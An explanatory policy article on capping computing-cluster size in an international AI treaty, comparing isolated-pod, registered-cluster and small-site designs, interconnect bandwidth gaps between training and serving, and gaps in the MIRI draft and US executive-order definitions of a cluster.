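# Caps on Cluster Size as a Treaty Rule for Serving AI Models

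## Why a treaty would limit the size of a cluster

A cluster cap is a proposed rule for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) that would limit how much computing capacity an operator may join by fast links at one site. Companies could keep running their existing AI models on many small, separate sites, but nobody could assemble the large networks of chips on which developers train new frontier models. So far the idea exists only in proposals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty text for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for a halt to frontier development. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

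Treaty drafters focus on hardware because it is the part of AI that outsiders can count, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for this focus: frontier development needs a lot of computing hardware, the hardware is bulky enough to detect, states can withhold it, inspectors can measure it, and few companies make or own it. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

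Counting chips is not enough to show whether they are training a model or running one, because the same chip can do both. To find out, an inspector would ordinarily need to see the code, the data and the model itself, which operators most want to hide. Operators could more easily let inspectors see how the chips are connected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that inspectors could check these connections with site visits and security cameras, without learning anything about what the chips are computing.

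### Chips, training and serving

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Running the model means multiplying those weights by numbers that represent the user's text or images. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do a huge number of these multiplications at once. The American company NVIDIA makes the best-known ones. They include the H100, which policy papers use as a standard for comparison, and the much faster Rubin, which is now in full production.

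Training sets a model's weights. At each step, the developer's machines run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the text that actually follows, and calculate which way and how far to move each weight. These corrections are called gradients. The machines apply them and start on the next batch. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a very large run that would repeat this step about 1.8 million times.

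Serving, or inference, uses a model's finished weights without changing them. The model takes a user's request and returns an answer, which it generates one token (a word fragment) at a time. The draft by Scher and colleagues legally distinguishes training from serving by whether the weights change, so it also treats later adjustment of an existing model as training.

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is the total number of additions and multiplications that a job takes, while FLOP/s is the number that the hardware can do each second. The draft would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A thousand H100s would need about twelve days to perform that many operations at full speed, or about 39 days at 30% of full speed, which Epoch AI assumes for a large run.

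Chips differ so much in performance that drafters convert them to H100-equivalents. One H100 performs 989 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) on 16-bit numbers. By that measure, a Rubin chip, which NVIDIA rates at 4,000 TFLOP/s, counts as about four H100s. But Scher and colleagues also allow a second measure, which multiplies the rate by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Newer chips gain most of their speed on short numbers, and Rubin's 8-bit rate of 17,500 TFLOP/s makes it count as almost nine H100s. If a treaty left the choice of measure open, parties could disagree about the size of a Rubin cluster by a factor of about two.

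### Levels of interconnect

The links that carry data between chips, called the interconnect, get slower with distance. Engineers care about both a link's bandwidth, the amount of data it carries each second, and its latency, the delay before data arrives. The rule mainly concerns bandwidth.

The table gives one current speed for each level. The first two rows describe NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a building at its Fairwater site near Atlanta, and Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a cluster that will spread over several buildings. For the longest links, Lockwood's *Multicluster training* quotes Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie on the company's private long-distance network.

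| Level | What the links join | Typical speed today | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | A few chips in one tray | 3 TB/s per chip | NVIDIA |
| Rack | 72 chips in one cabinet | 3 TB/s per chip | NVIDIA |
| Hall | Up to hundreds of thousands of chips in one building | 800 Gb/s per chip | Microsoft |
| Campus | Groups of buildings | 16 to 48 Pb/s between two groups, shared by all chips | Meta |
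| Long distance | Sites in different regions | Up to 400 Tb/s, shared by all chips | Lockwood |

A byte (B) is eight bits (b), so 800 Gb/s is 0.1 TB/s. A Pb is a thousand Tb.

The server and the rack have the same link speed because NVIDIA has merged them. In an H100 system, the fastest links usually stop at the edge of an eight-chip box. In the newer rack they connect all 72 chips, so the natural unit of fast-linked hardware has grown from 8 H100-equivalents to about 290, on the 16-bit count. A rule that permitted "one server" would now allow far more computing power than its drafters intended. The published link speeds also differ. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* gives 3.6 TB/s per chip, while NVIDIA's own page now gives 3 TB/s.

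A Rubin chip has about a seventh as much bandwidth to the network outside its rack as to its neighbours in the rack. Bandwidth drops again between buildings, since Meta provides roughly 4.5 times less capacity leaving a building's network than there is inside it. If 100,000 chips shared 400 Tb/s of long-distance capacity, each would have 4 Gb/s, one two-hundredth of what a chip has inside the Fairwater building. Ordinary internet lines are far slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* puts a typical consumer's upload speed at around 60 Mb/s for a whole household.

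A fabric is a fast network that joins many racks so that they can work on one job. Companies build fabrics on the scale of Fairwater largely for training. Microsoft writes that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility, which is why it joins its sites with dedicated fibre.

### One copy and many copies

Large models do not fit on one chip. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, fill about 810 GB at 16 bits each, more than the 640 GB that eight H100s hold. Engineers therefore split a single copy of the model over many chips, usually by dividing each multiplication among chips and also assigning different layers to different groups of chips. The chips have to pass intermediate results to one another for every token, and a slow link would leave them idle. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026)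 puts the group of chips that holds one copy at dozens to low hundreds, in both training and serving. Meta spread each copy of Llama 3.1 405B over 128 H100s for most of its training, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that a group of about that size would also serve the model efficiently.

So far training and serving look the same. They part company over what happens between one copy and the next.

A single copy of the model would take far too long to work through the training text, so developers run many copies at once, a method called data parallelism. Each copy computes gradients from its own share of the batch. The copies then average their gradients and apply the same correction, so they all begin the next step with identical weights. Without the averaging, they would gradually become different models. The batch sizes that Scher and Thiergart report for Llama 3.1 405B imply around 125 copies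 on some 16,000 chips, exchanging gradients every 6.2 seconds. Each set of gradients is about as large as the model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that these exchanges are why developers have traditionally trained inside one cluster with specialised networking equipment.

A company that serves a popular model runs many copies of it, but each copy answers its own users and needs nothing from the others. Apart from the occasional loading of the weights, only text moves in and out of each copy, and this is tiny compared with the data that servers exchange during training. On a small test bench of four chips in two servers, Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that training sent about 100,000 times as much data between the servers as serving did. They acknowledge that four older chips running small models are weak evidence about a data centre, though the reason for the gap does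 not depend on the size of the bench.

A cap on cluster size would stall large-scale training but barely affect serving. It would keep the links within each copy of a model fast and allow only slow links between copies. A small group of chips with fast links inside and only slow links to the outside is called a pod. A pod can still train a model, but only by itself, so a run that took Meta's 16,000 chips two months would take a pod of 128 chips about twenty years.

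That argument holds best for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and developers train it on the results. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which resemble serving. Epoch AI expects this kind of work to use much of the computing in very large future projects, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether limits on interconnect would stop it. Researchers have also developed low-communication training, in which copies of a model work separately for many steps and rarely exchange results. Treaty drafters therefore cannot assume that the gap between training and serving will stay as wide as it is now.

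### The rule and what it leaves open

In its simplest form, the rule lets an operator run any number of small sites but bans large fabrics. The cluster cap is the maximum size allowed. Some proposals replace or supplement the cap with a registration threshold, above which an operator may keep a cluster but must declare it and accept monitoring.

Treaties can also regulate chips in other ways. A cap on the total FLOP of a training run applies regardless of which machines perform the computation, so inspectors must find out what the chips did. A cap on a country's chips limits how many it has but lets it wire them all together. A ban on a type of chip prevents its use for serving as well as training. A treaty can combine these rules with a cluster cap, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) found several of these rules together in the proposals it compared.

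The drafters of a cluster cap have four matters to settle, and the first is what counts as one cluster. A cap that defined a cluster only by address would miss Meta's design, which connects chips across several buildings. One that defined it only by cabling would permit a hall full of unconnected racks, which an operator could later connect in days or weeks.

The cap must be high enough for a site to hold at least one copy of a large model and run it efficiently, but low enough to constrain training. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which is a small fraction of a single Rubin rack. Banning clusters above that size, instead of monitoring them, would outlaw the rack that NVIDIA now sells for serving large models.

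The links between permitted sites matter as much as the size of each site, because with no limit on links, an operator could obey the cap at every site and still combine them into a training cluster. Every serving site needs some outside connection, and one with enough bandwidth can carry the gradients exchanged in training. Epoch AI concluded that a company could train one very large model across 23 sites in the eastern United States if it laid its own fibre between them. Those sites would be far larger than a cluster cap would allow, but smaller sites could be linked in the same way.

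Finally, checking compliance with a cap would have to rely mainly on records of where chips go, operators' own declarations, and on-site inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A cap in the tens or hundreds of chips is far below that threshold, and it would push the industry towards sites that satellites miss.

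## The proposals and how they differ

People use similar words for three different rules, and whether a treaty would scatter the industry across many sites depends on which rule its drafters choose. An isolated-pod rule limits how many chips may have fast links to one another, but allows any number of pods in one hall. A registration rule permits clusters of any size as long as inspectors can monitor the large ones. A small-site rule would limit how many chips an operator may keep in one place.

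Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the pod to Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, who described it in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* in January 2024. Scher and Thiergart adapted it for treaties later that year. The registration rule comes from the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025.

| Design | Who proposed it | What happens above the limit | Purpose |
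|---|---|---|---|
| Pod fixed at the factory | Kulp and colleagues | The chips cannot exchange data at high speed | To exempt some chips from export controls |
| Pod fitted to existing chips | Scher and Thiergart | Network equipment holds traffic to about 1 Mb/s | To show that a data centre is not training a large model |
| Registered cluster | Scher and colleagues | The owner must keep the chips in a declared facility and accept monitoring | To catch forbidden training while old models stay in service |
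| Small separate site | Apparently nobody, as a rule in its own right | The site would be illegal | To slow down a country that abandons the treaty |

### Isolated pods

Kulp and colleagues designed their version, the Fixed Set, for export controls. The paper's subtitle, as given in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to technical ways to exempt products that would otherwise fall into two categories of American export control. The US government would have less reason to block a chip sale if foreign buyers could never join the chips into a supercomputer.

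A later paper that Kulp co-wrote, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes more fully how this would work. In its scheme, each chip has permission to exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in its pod. A secure component called a hardware root of trust protects these permissions against tampering. If somebody alters the chips' internal software or connects an extra chip, the pod stops working.

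The same researchers also describe a looser, adjustable cap. Every chip would have a cryptographic identity and a maximum number of partners, and it would check a partner's identity before sending any data. Only a regulator could raise the maximum. This would suit a treaty better than a permanent limit because the regulator could set a different cap for each operator. However, nobody yet knows whether a regulator could change the caps remotely without enabling attackers to do the same.

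Both versions have weak points. Chips in large installations fail regularly, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how an operator could replace one in a fixed pod without weakening the limit. An attacker also would not have to break into every chip, because once the chips in a pod have averaged their gradients, a few compromised devices could send the average to the next pod.

The Fixed Set would also not restrict the chips that companies already own. Scher and Thiergart therefore moved the limit from the chip to the network. They propose a physical switch on each pod's outside connection. One setting would allow normal speeds of around 400 Gb/s, and the other about 1 Mb/s. Inspectors and security cameras could confirm which setting the operator is using.

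Scher and Thiergart suggest that limits on the order of a hundred chips may be effective, and they use 128 H100s as their example. They also imagine a company that runs 128 pods of that size, for a total of 16,384 chips, about as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. All of them could stay in the same building. With newer hardware, it matters whether the limit counts chips or H100-equivalents. A limit of 128 chips would allow one full 72-chip Vera Rubin rack and most of another, whereas a limit of 128 H100-equivalents would not allow even one rack.

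The figure of 1 Mb/s comes from comparing the bandwidth needed into and out of a pod for training and for serving. Scher and Thiergart calculate that the gradient exchanges for training Llama 3.1 405B need 131 GB/s in each direction. For serving, they start from a test in which 16 chips read about 5,000 tokens a second, and they scale this up to 128 chips. They allow 17 bits per token, enough to identify any entry in the model's vocabulary of 128,000. This comes to 85 KB/s, so training needs roughly 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

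Low-communication training narrows this gap. If a developer shrinks the gradients a hundredfold and exchanges them a hundredth as often, the requirement falls to 13.1 MB/s, which is still about 150 times what serving needs. A limit of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) would give serving about 1.5 times the bandwidth it needs, while making even low-communication training about a hundred times slower.

A developer could also split a single, very deep model across many pods, which would pass on intermediate results instead of gradients. The same researchers estimate that the limit would let through only 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 if the developer compressed the data a hundredfold, compared with about 2.6 million a second in Meta's training run.

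All these numbers are meant as illustrations. The serving estimate is the least reliable, because it extrapolates from 16 chips to 128 and faster chips handle more tokens each second. Pods of current hardware would probably need a higher limit.

At 1 Mb/s, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let the operator use the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, the same load takes about 16 seconds. An operator could misuse these fast periods to exchange gradients, but exchanges every two days would be far too rare for any method known to work. At Meta's pace, a pod could complete almost 28,000 training steps in 48 hours. In the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, copies of much smaller models trained separately for at most about 500 steps between exchanges.

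Hidden links are a more serious problem. A pod could join a distributed training run over a 500 Mb/s connection, about the speed of a 5G phone. One proposed remedy is for operators to enclose each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The bandwidth limit would also have a drawback for users, because pods that generate images, audio or video might need more bandwidth than the rule allows.

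They think engineers could have the equipment ready in under two years, mostly by adapting existing products. But engineers could remove it just as easily. A government that left the treaty, as the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, could soon restore the fast links, whereas a Fixed Set would be much harder to undo.

### Registered clusters

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the broader aim of preventing anyone from building artificial superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. They define superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the halt, possibly for decades. The agreement's main restriction is on the computation used in each training run. It uses cluster size to determine which chips inspectors have to watch.

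The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would apply to new models. Developers could keep adjusting models that predate the agreement, but with no more than 10^23 FLOP. To do a run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to report it in advance, give inspectors access to the code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission.

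These limits would restrict training immediately. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by then. Companies could keep serving all of them but could not train new ones on the same scale. The drafters set the ceiling below existing practice because algorithms improve, and each year developers need only about a third as much computation as the year before to reach a given level of ability. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which obliged the great powers to scrap dozens of warships, as a precedent for a limit below current levels.

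The draft's figure of 16 H100-equivalents is a threshold for monitoring, unlike the 128 chips in a pod. Any set of chips above it (a "covered chip cluster") may exist only in a facility that its government has declared. Inspectors would then check that the chips were not training forbidden models by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning some of the operator's computations. If they could not confirm this, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

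A company could therefore serve an old model on 100,000 chips in one hall, with the fast network between them still in place. The treaty's technical body could also restrict the bandwidth between the chips. Scher and colleagues mention slow cables as one way to permit serving but not training. In their agreement, the pod is an optional way to monitor a large hall.

The draft would also require governments to bring all their covered clusters into declared facilities within 120 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely. Sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents could stay outside these facilities, provided nobody networked them into a larger cluster.

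This draft prohibits governments from splitting a cluster to get under the threshold and escape monitoring. Even if a government declares every site, the technical body can order it to consolidate them. The draft also restricts research into training methods that would work across unmonitored sites. These provisions do not support a network of small serving sites.

### Small separate sites

No published treaty proposal appears to require small, physically separate sites. The idea exists mainly as a stricter form of the pod, with each pod in its own building, or as a by-product of registration, which leaves the smallest sets of chips where they are.

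Scher and Thiergart come closest when they consider which data centres inspectors could safely ignore. A site with few chips might qualify, once an inspection had confirmed the number. But they note that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could use low-communication training to carry out one large run together.

Another proposed arrangement would suit scattered hardware. One monitored data centre would hold a small but essential part of a model, such as a single layer, while unmonitored sites held the rest. Nobody could get an answer from the model without going through the monitored centre. Inspectors could thus control who served the model, but they would not know what else the other sites were doing with their chips, which could include training.

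The case for separate buildings depends on distance. An engineer can join two pods in the same hall with a cable, but joining pods in different towns requires laying fibre or moving the chips, and both take time.

### Gathering chips or scattering them

The strongest argument for consolidation is that it makes monitoring easier. Ten halls of 100,000 H100-equivalents each would hold a million in total, and a treaty body could station inspectors in all of them. Split into clusters of 128, the same chips would occupy about 7,800 separate sites, roughly ten times the number of nuclear facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors. Inspectors would also find it harder to recognise an undeclared site among thousands of small legal ones, whereas if all legal clusters were in a few known halls, a rack of AI chips anywhere else would be suspicious.

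Each visit to a small site would be simple. An inspector could count the chips and check the line that leaves the building. In a hall of 128 pods, which might stand only a few metres apart, inspectors would have to rule out hidden cables and radio links between any two pods.

Technology might eventually make scattered chips easier to track. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that would reply to signals from servers in known places, with the delay indicating roughly how far away each chip was. Scher and colleagues accept that secure mechanisms in the chips could make consolidation unnecessary, but expect these to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they see no workable alternative to consolidation except destroying the chips.

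The case for dispersal is stronger on breakout, an attempt to build a forbidden system before other countries can stop it. A government that expelled the inspectors from a fully wired hall of 100,000 H100s could start training at once. At 30% of full speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's ceiling, would take about 39 days. If the operator had divided the hall into pods, engineers would first need days or weeks to rewire it. If the chips were spread across hundreds of buildings, the government would have to collect them or connect the buildings.

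How much time this would add is uncertain. Under the draft, governments would have 120 days to gather their chips, and a government planning a breakout could presumably work as fast if it had somewhere to put them. Scher and colleagues warn that consolidation could take longer where a country has to build more data-centre space. A dispersal rule would therefore add little time if the old halls stood empty with their power and cooling intact, so drafters would have to require operators to dismantle those halls. They would also have to limit the links between sites, or the government might not need to move any chips.

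The same researchers acknowledge that breakout is a weakness of their plan. If the world gave up its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They accept a shorter warning time so that people can keep using existing AI, and rely on other governments to notice a violation and intervene.

Intervention is easier when the chips are in a few known places. The drafters count this in favour of consolidation, since a government that knows others could disable its halls has less reason to cheat. But the government may also see the register of its halls as a target list for its enemies. Scattered sites would be more likely to survive an attack and could keep some services running afterwards, but they would give the same protection to a government that was breaking the treaty.

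Small sites would be easier to rob or seize. A pod of 128 H100s fits into sixteen servers and would have cost about $4 million in mid-2025. Operators could hardly protect thousands of these pods as well as they protect a major data centre, and each pod would contain a full copy of the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping weights in a few very secure places, because inspectors can supervise how people use a model only if they know where all the copies are.

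Consolidation would also be cheaper for the large companies. They could keep their buildings, although they would have to admit inspectors and would lose the use of their chips whenever verification failed. Dispersal would force them to abandon data centres that cost billions of dollars and to pay for power, cooling and security at every new site. The best commercial argument for small sites is that they are easy to house. At about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, a pod of 128 would draw around 130 kilowatts, so operators could put it in an ordinary commercial building, even in places where the grid could not support a giant campus.

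For a treaty that has to start with existing halls, pods inside declared halls look like a better choice than separate sites. Inspectors would have few places to visit and companies could keep their buildings, but nobody would have a large training fabric ready for use. The weakness is that if a government decided to rewire, there would be only a few weeks' warning. A drafter who thinks that is too little has good reason to prefer separate sites, but should be prepared to pay for them.

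Governments might dislike either arrangement. Under the draft, they would have to accept foreign inspectors in commercial data centres and perhaps in military ones. Inspectors could have less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on automated checks, but Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might consider this unfair. They also admit that a government could use centralised AI infrastructure to strengthen authoritarian rule, although they think an unrestricted race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of this. The US government might have to compensate owners if it took their chips to centralise them.

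Dispersal would avoid creating a short list of targets and would leave more chips with their present owners. It would also require more trust. The drafters expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and thousands of small sites would give both more reason for suspicion. If those sites were spread over many countries, more governments would have to take part. Scher and Thiergart favour centralisation partly because it reduces the number of governments whose cooperation is essential.

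The proposals name no government or AI company that has endorsed a cluster cap, so it is unclear whether any has. Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, but support may have emerged since then.

American export policy offers a loose parallel. Capacity's *Washington AI Nvidia chip rules could threaten digital sovereignty* describes a draft rule that would extend licensing of AI chip exports to almost every country. Buyers of up to 1,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips would face a fairly simple review, and buyers who wanted larger clusters would have to meet further requirements. This is closer to a registration threshold than to a cap, because a buyer who met the requirements could still build a large cluster. The threshold also depends on how many chips a company buys, regardless of how it later connects them. Officials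 could still revise or drop the draft.

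## Defining what counts as one cluster

All of these rules need a legal test of which chips make up a cluster and how large it is. Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed test for a treaty. Under their draft, a covered chip cluster has more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed, and its chips are in the same place, are connected by fast links, or work together over a network. The US government had earlier written two definitions for far larger clusters. All three texts leave gaps, some of which could change the number of chips allowed by a factor of four.

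### The unit of size

A limit on the number of chips would be the easiest to inspect, but it would allow more computing power with each new generation of chips. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists chips ranging from Google's TPU v5e, at about a fifth of the speed of an H100, to an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, at more than twice the speed of an H100.

Drafters could also measure clusters by electrical power. The White House's July 2025 *executive order accelerating federal permitting of data center infrastructure* applies to AI facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load. Power is easy to meter and hard to hide at that scale. But 16 H100-equivalents draw only about 16 kilowatts, too little to stand out. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so a power limit would also loosen over time.

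Counting in H100-equivalents avoids both problems. To convert a system, an inspector adds up the rated 16-bit speeds of its chips and divides by 990 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, has a total speed of 162,000 TFLOP/s, so it counts as about 164 H100-equivalents. The table lists several other systems converted the same way, using Rahman's figures. It also lists their memory, which became part of the definition in 2026.

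| System | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Accelerator memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 server | 8 | 8 | 640 GB |
| Two H100 servers | 16 | 16 | 1,280 GB |
| One Blackwell server | 8 | 18 | 1,536 GB |
| Part of a Google TPU v6e pod | 32 | 30 | 1,024 GB |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | 164 | 13,824 GB |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 233 | 49,152 GB |
| NVIDIA DGX H100 SuperPOD | 256 | 256 | 20,480 GB |

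Scher and colleagues apply their limit to "aggregate effective computing capacity". The word "effective" is risky because chips rarely reach their rated speed. An operator whose chips ran at 30% of rated speed could claim that 53 H100s had the effective capacity of 16. The 2025 draft prevents this by basing capacity on the sum of the chips' ratings. A drafter who borrows the definition should keep those words.

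A treaty also has to define an AI chip. The draft covers chips designed mainly for AI, as well as other hardware that an operator could adapt for it, such as some graphics cards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates the two, and rely on total speed instead. If a group of chips could train or run AI models and its total speed exceeds the limit, its owner must accept monitoring.

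### The number format

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and the draft's second measure, total processing performance (TPP), corrects for this by multiplying speed by length:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × length in bits

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can do each second. Each step is a multiplication followed by an addition, so it counts as two operations. An H100 does 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. At 8 bits, the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP stays the same. Advertised speeds usually count the multiplication and the addition separately, so using 990 in the formula instead of 495 would wrongly double the TPP.

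For Rubin chips, the choice of bit length still matters. An owner could keep three of them unmonitored if TPP uses the 16-bit speed, but only one if it uses the 8-bit speed.

The draft's definition of a covered cluster favours TPP but does not specify which bit length to use for a chip that supports several. For training runs, Scher and colleagues count operations in whichever of two ways gives the higher total. A drafter could apply the same rule to chips by using the bit length that gives the highest TPP.

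Drafters also need to exclude speed gains from sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero. Manufacturers often advertise speeds that assume the chip can skip half of all multiplications, which doubles the figure. Scher and colleagues exclude these inflated speeds.

### When chips belong together

The definition covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit. Read literally, "set of AI chips" doesn't require the chips to be connected, so 17 H100s in 17 different countries would be a "set". Scher and colleagues almost certainly did not mean this, because elsewhere they discuss small groups of chips that stay outside the definition. A treaty should omit "set of AI chips" and rely on the definition of a networked cluster.

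That definition has three clauses, and chips count together if they meet any one of them.

Chips belong to one cluster if they are "physically co-located". The draft gives no maximum distance, but one of its examples is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, which suggests that the building is the unit. This is the easiest clause for inspectors to check, because they only have to count the chips in a building, without tracing cables or learning what the chips do. The clause also covers unconnected racks and chips in storage.

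The co-location clause works for registration but would defeat an isolated-pod rule, because it would merge all the pods in a hall into a single cluster. A pod rule therefore has to define clusters by their links alone. A small-site rule should keep the co-location clause and add a minimum distance between sites. Without that minimum, an operator could put one pod in each building along a street.

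**Bandwidth.** Chips in different places still count together if the bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), justifies this threshold on the grounds that it is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. That comparison does not establish whether 25 Gbit/s is slow enough to hinder training.

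Inspectors can mostly observe bandwidth as well, by following the cables and reading the ports' rated speeds, though they might miss a hidden link. The treaty should count each port's rated speed, because an operator who set a 400 Gbit/s port to 10 Gbit/s in software could restore the full speed within minutes.

The draft defines the 25 Gbit/s limit as a "sum of bandwidth between distinct hosts", but it is unclear which links count towards the sum. The limit might apply to each pair of servers, as the drafters' comparison with internet connections suggests. It could also apply to the total for the whole group. Rahman reports an average American upload speed of 57 Mbit/s, so about 440 sites with ordinary internet lines would together exceed 25 Gbit/s. On that reading, the bandwidth clause would cover a large scattered training network, but also many harmless groups of computers if they had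 enough AI chips between them.

**Shared work.** Chips also count as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", however slow the connection. This depends on how the operator uses the chips or intends to use them, so an inspector who finds a room with 16 H100s and an internet line cannot tell from the hardware whether the chips belong to a larger cluster. MIRI acknowledges that the owner could deny it. Inspectors would then need evidence such as software logs or a witness to prove otherwise. The clause is therefore more useful for punishing a known violation than for finding a new one.

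The definition may also be too broad. A company that served one model from a thousand small sites would probably use a central system to send each request to a site with spare capacity. Those sites would arguably be performing a workload together. A cluster cap based on this definition could therefore outlaw the dispersed serving it is meant to allow. Drafters could avoid this by listing what sites may not exchange: gradients, updated weights, and the intermediate results of a model split between sites.

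### The American definitions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register (2023), required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The order covered machines in a single data centre, connected at over 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. This definition was to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own.

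The department proposed a definition in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, raised the threshold for connection speed to 300 Gbit/s, and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. Secondary accounts sometimes confuse the two texts. Rahman, for example, gives 300 Gbit/s for both.

| | Executive Order 14110 | Commerce proposal | Scher and colleagues |
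|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second | More than 16 H100-equivalents (about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) |
| Connection speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 25 Gbit/s |
| Location | One data centre | Anywhere | Anywhere, but sharing a location is enough |
| How chips come to count together | They must meet both the speed and the location condition | They must meet the speed condition | They must meet any one of three clauses |
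| Status | Revoked in January 2025 | Not final by November 2024 | Proposal |

Neither American text governed clusters for long. The proposed rule was still unfinished in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and a later order in the Federal Register (2025) required officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked one.

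Both texts count operations without specifying how many bits each number has. At 16 bits, about 101,000 H100s would reach 10^20 operations per second, but at 8 bits about 50,500 would be enough. The executive order also did not exclude sparsity, which inflates the 8-bit speed and lowers the count to about 25,000 chips. The Commerce Department excluded sparsity and specified that a multiply-accumulate step counts as two operations, but it left the number format open. The format matters even more for newer chips, since reaching the threshold would take 25,000 Rubin chips at 16 bits but only about 5,700 at 8 bits.

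The executive order's location condition would have been easy to avoid. A company with 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres could have joined them by fast fibre and trained one model on both without having to report them, because neither site would have reached 10^20 operations per second on the 16-bit count. The order used the same definition to decide which training runs by foreign customers American cloud companies would have to report, so that rule would have had the same gap. Under the Commerce proposal, the two sites would count as one cluster of 120,000 H100s if officials accepted the long-distance fibre as "data center networking".

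Both texts cover machines that are "transitively connected". If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster, even without a direct link between A and C. This wording suits real data centres, where most machines reach one another through switches. A treaty could use the same wording to prevent an operator from counting a long chain of small groups as separate clusters.

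The American drafters did not specify whether the 300 Gbit/s threshold in the Commerce proposal applies to a single cable or to all the cables from one machine. An eight-chip server with a 200 Gbit/s cable for each chip has 1,600 Gbit/s in total, but no single cable exceeds the threshold. A treaty should count the total for each machine, because an operator could otherwise avoid the threshold by replacing one fast cable with several slower ones.

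The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, few enough that officials could have settled doubtful cases by contacting the companies directly. The cluster threshold that Scher and colleagues propose is about 6,300 times lower, measured at 16-bit precision. At that threshold, doubtful cases would arise daily, and inspectors from rival countries would have to agree on them.

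### The memory test

Scher and colleagues considered memory when they wrote their definition in 2025 but judged that speed mattered more. In April 2026, MIRI added a memory limit, so the definition now also covers a cluster if its accelerators have more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 GB). Drafters should check which version they are copying, because the treaty text on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about superintelligence, still lacked the memory limit in June 2026.

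MIRI made the change because some slow chips have a lot of memory. NVIDIA's older A100 is less than a third as fast as an H100 but can have the same 80 GB of memory. Fifty A100s therefore count as only 15.8 H100-equivalents, just under the speed limit, but together they hold 4,000 GB.

The extra memory lets each site train a larger model. During training, the chips store the model's gradients and other working values as well as its weights. Rahman's figures imply roughly 14 to 17 bytes per weight, compared with 2 bytes when serving at 16 bits. A site with 4,000 GB can train a model of up to about 240 billion weights, compared with about 91 billion for a site with 1,280 GB.

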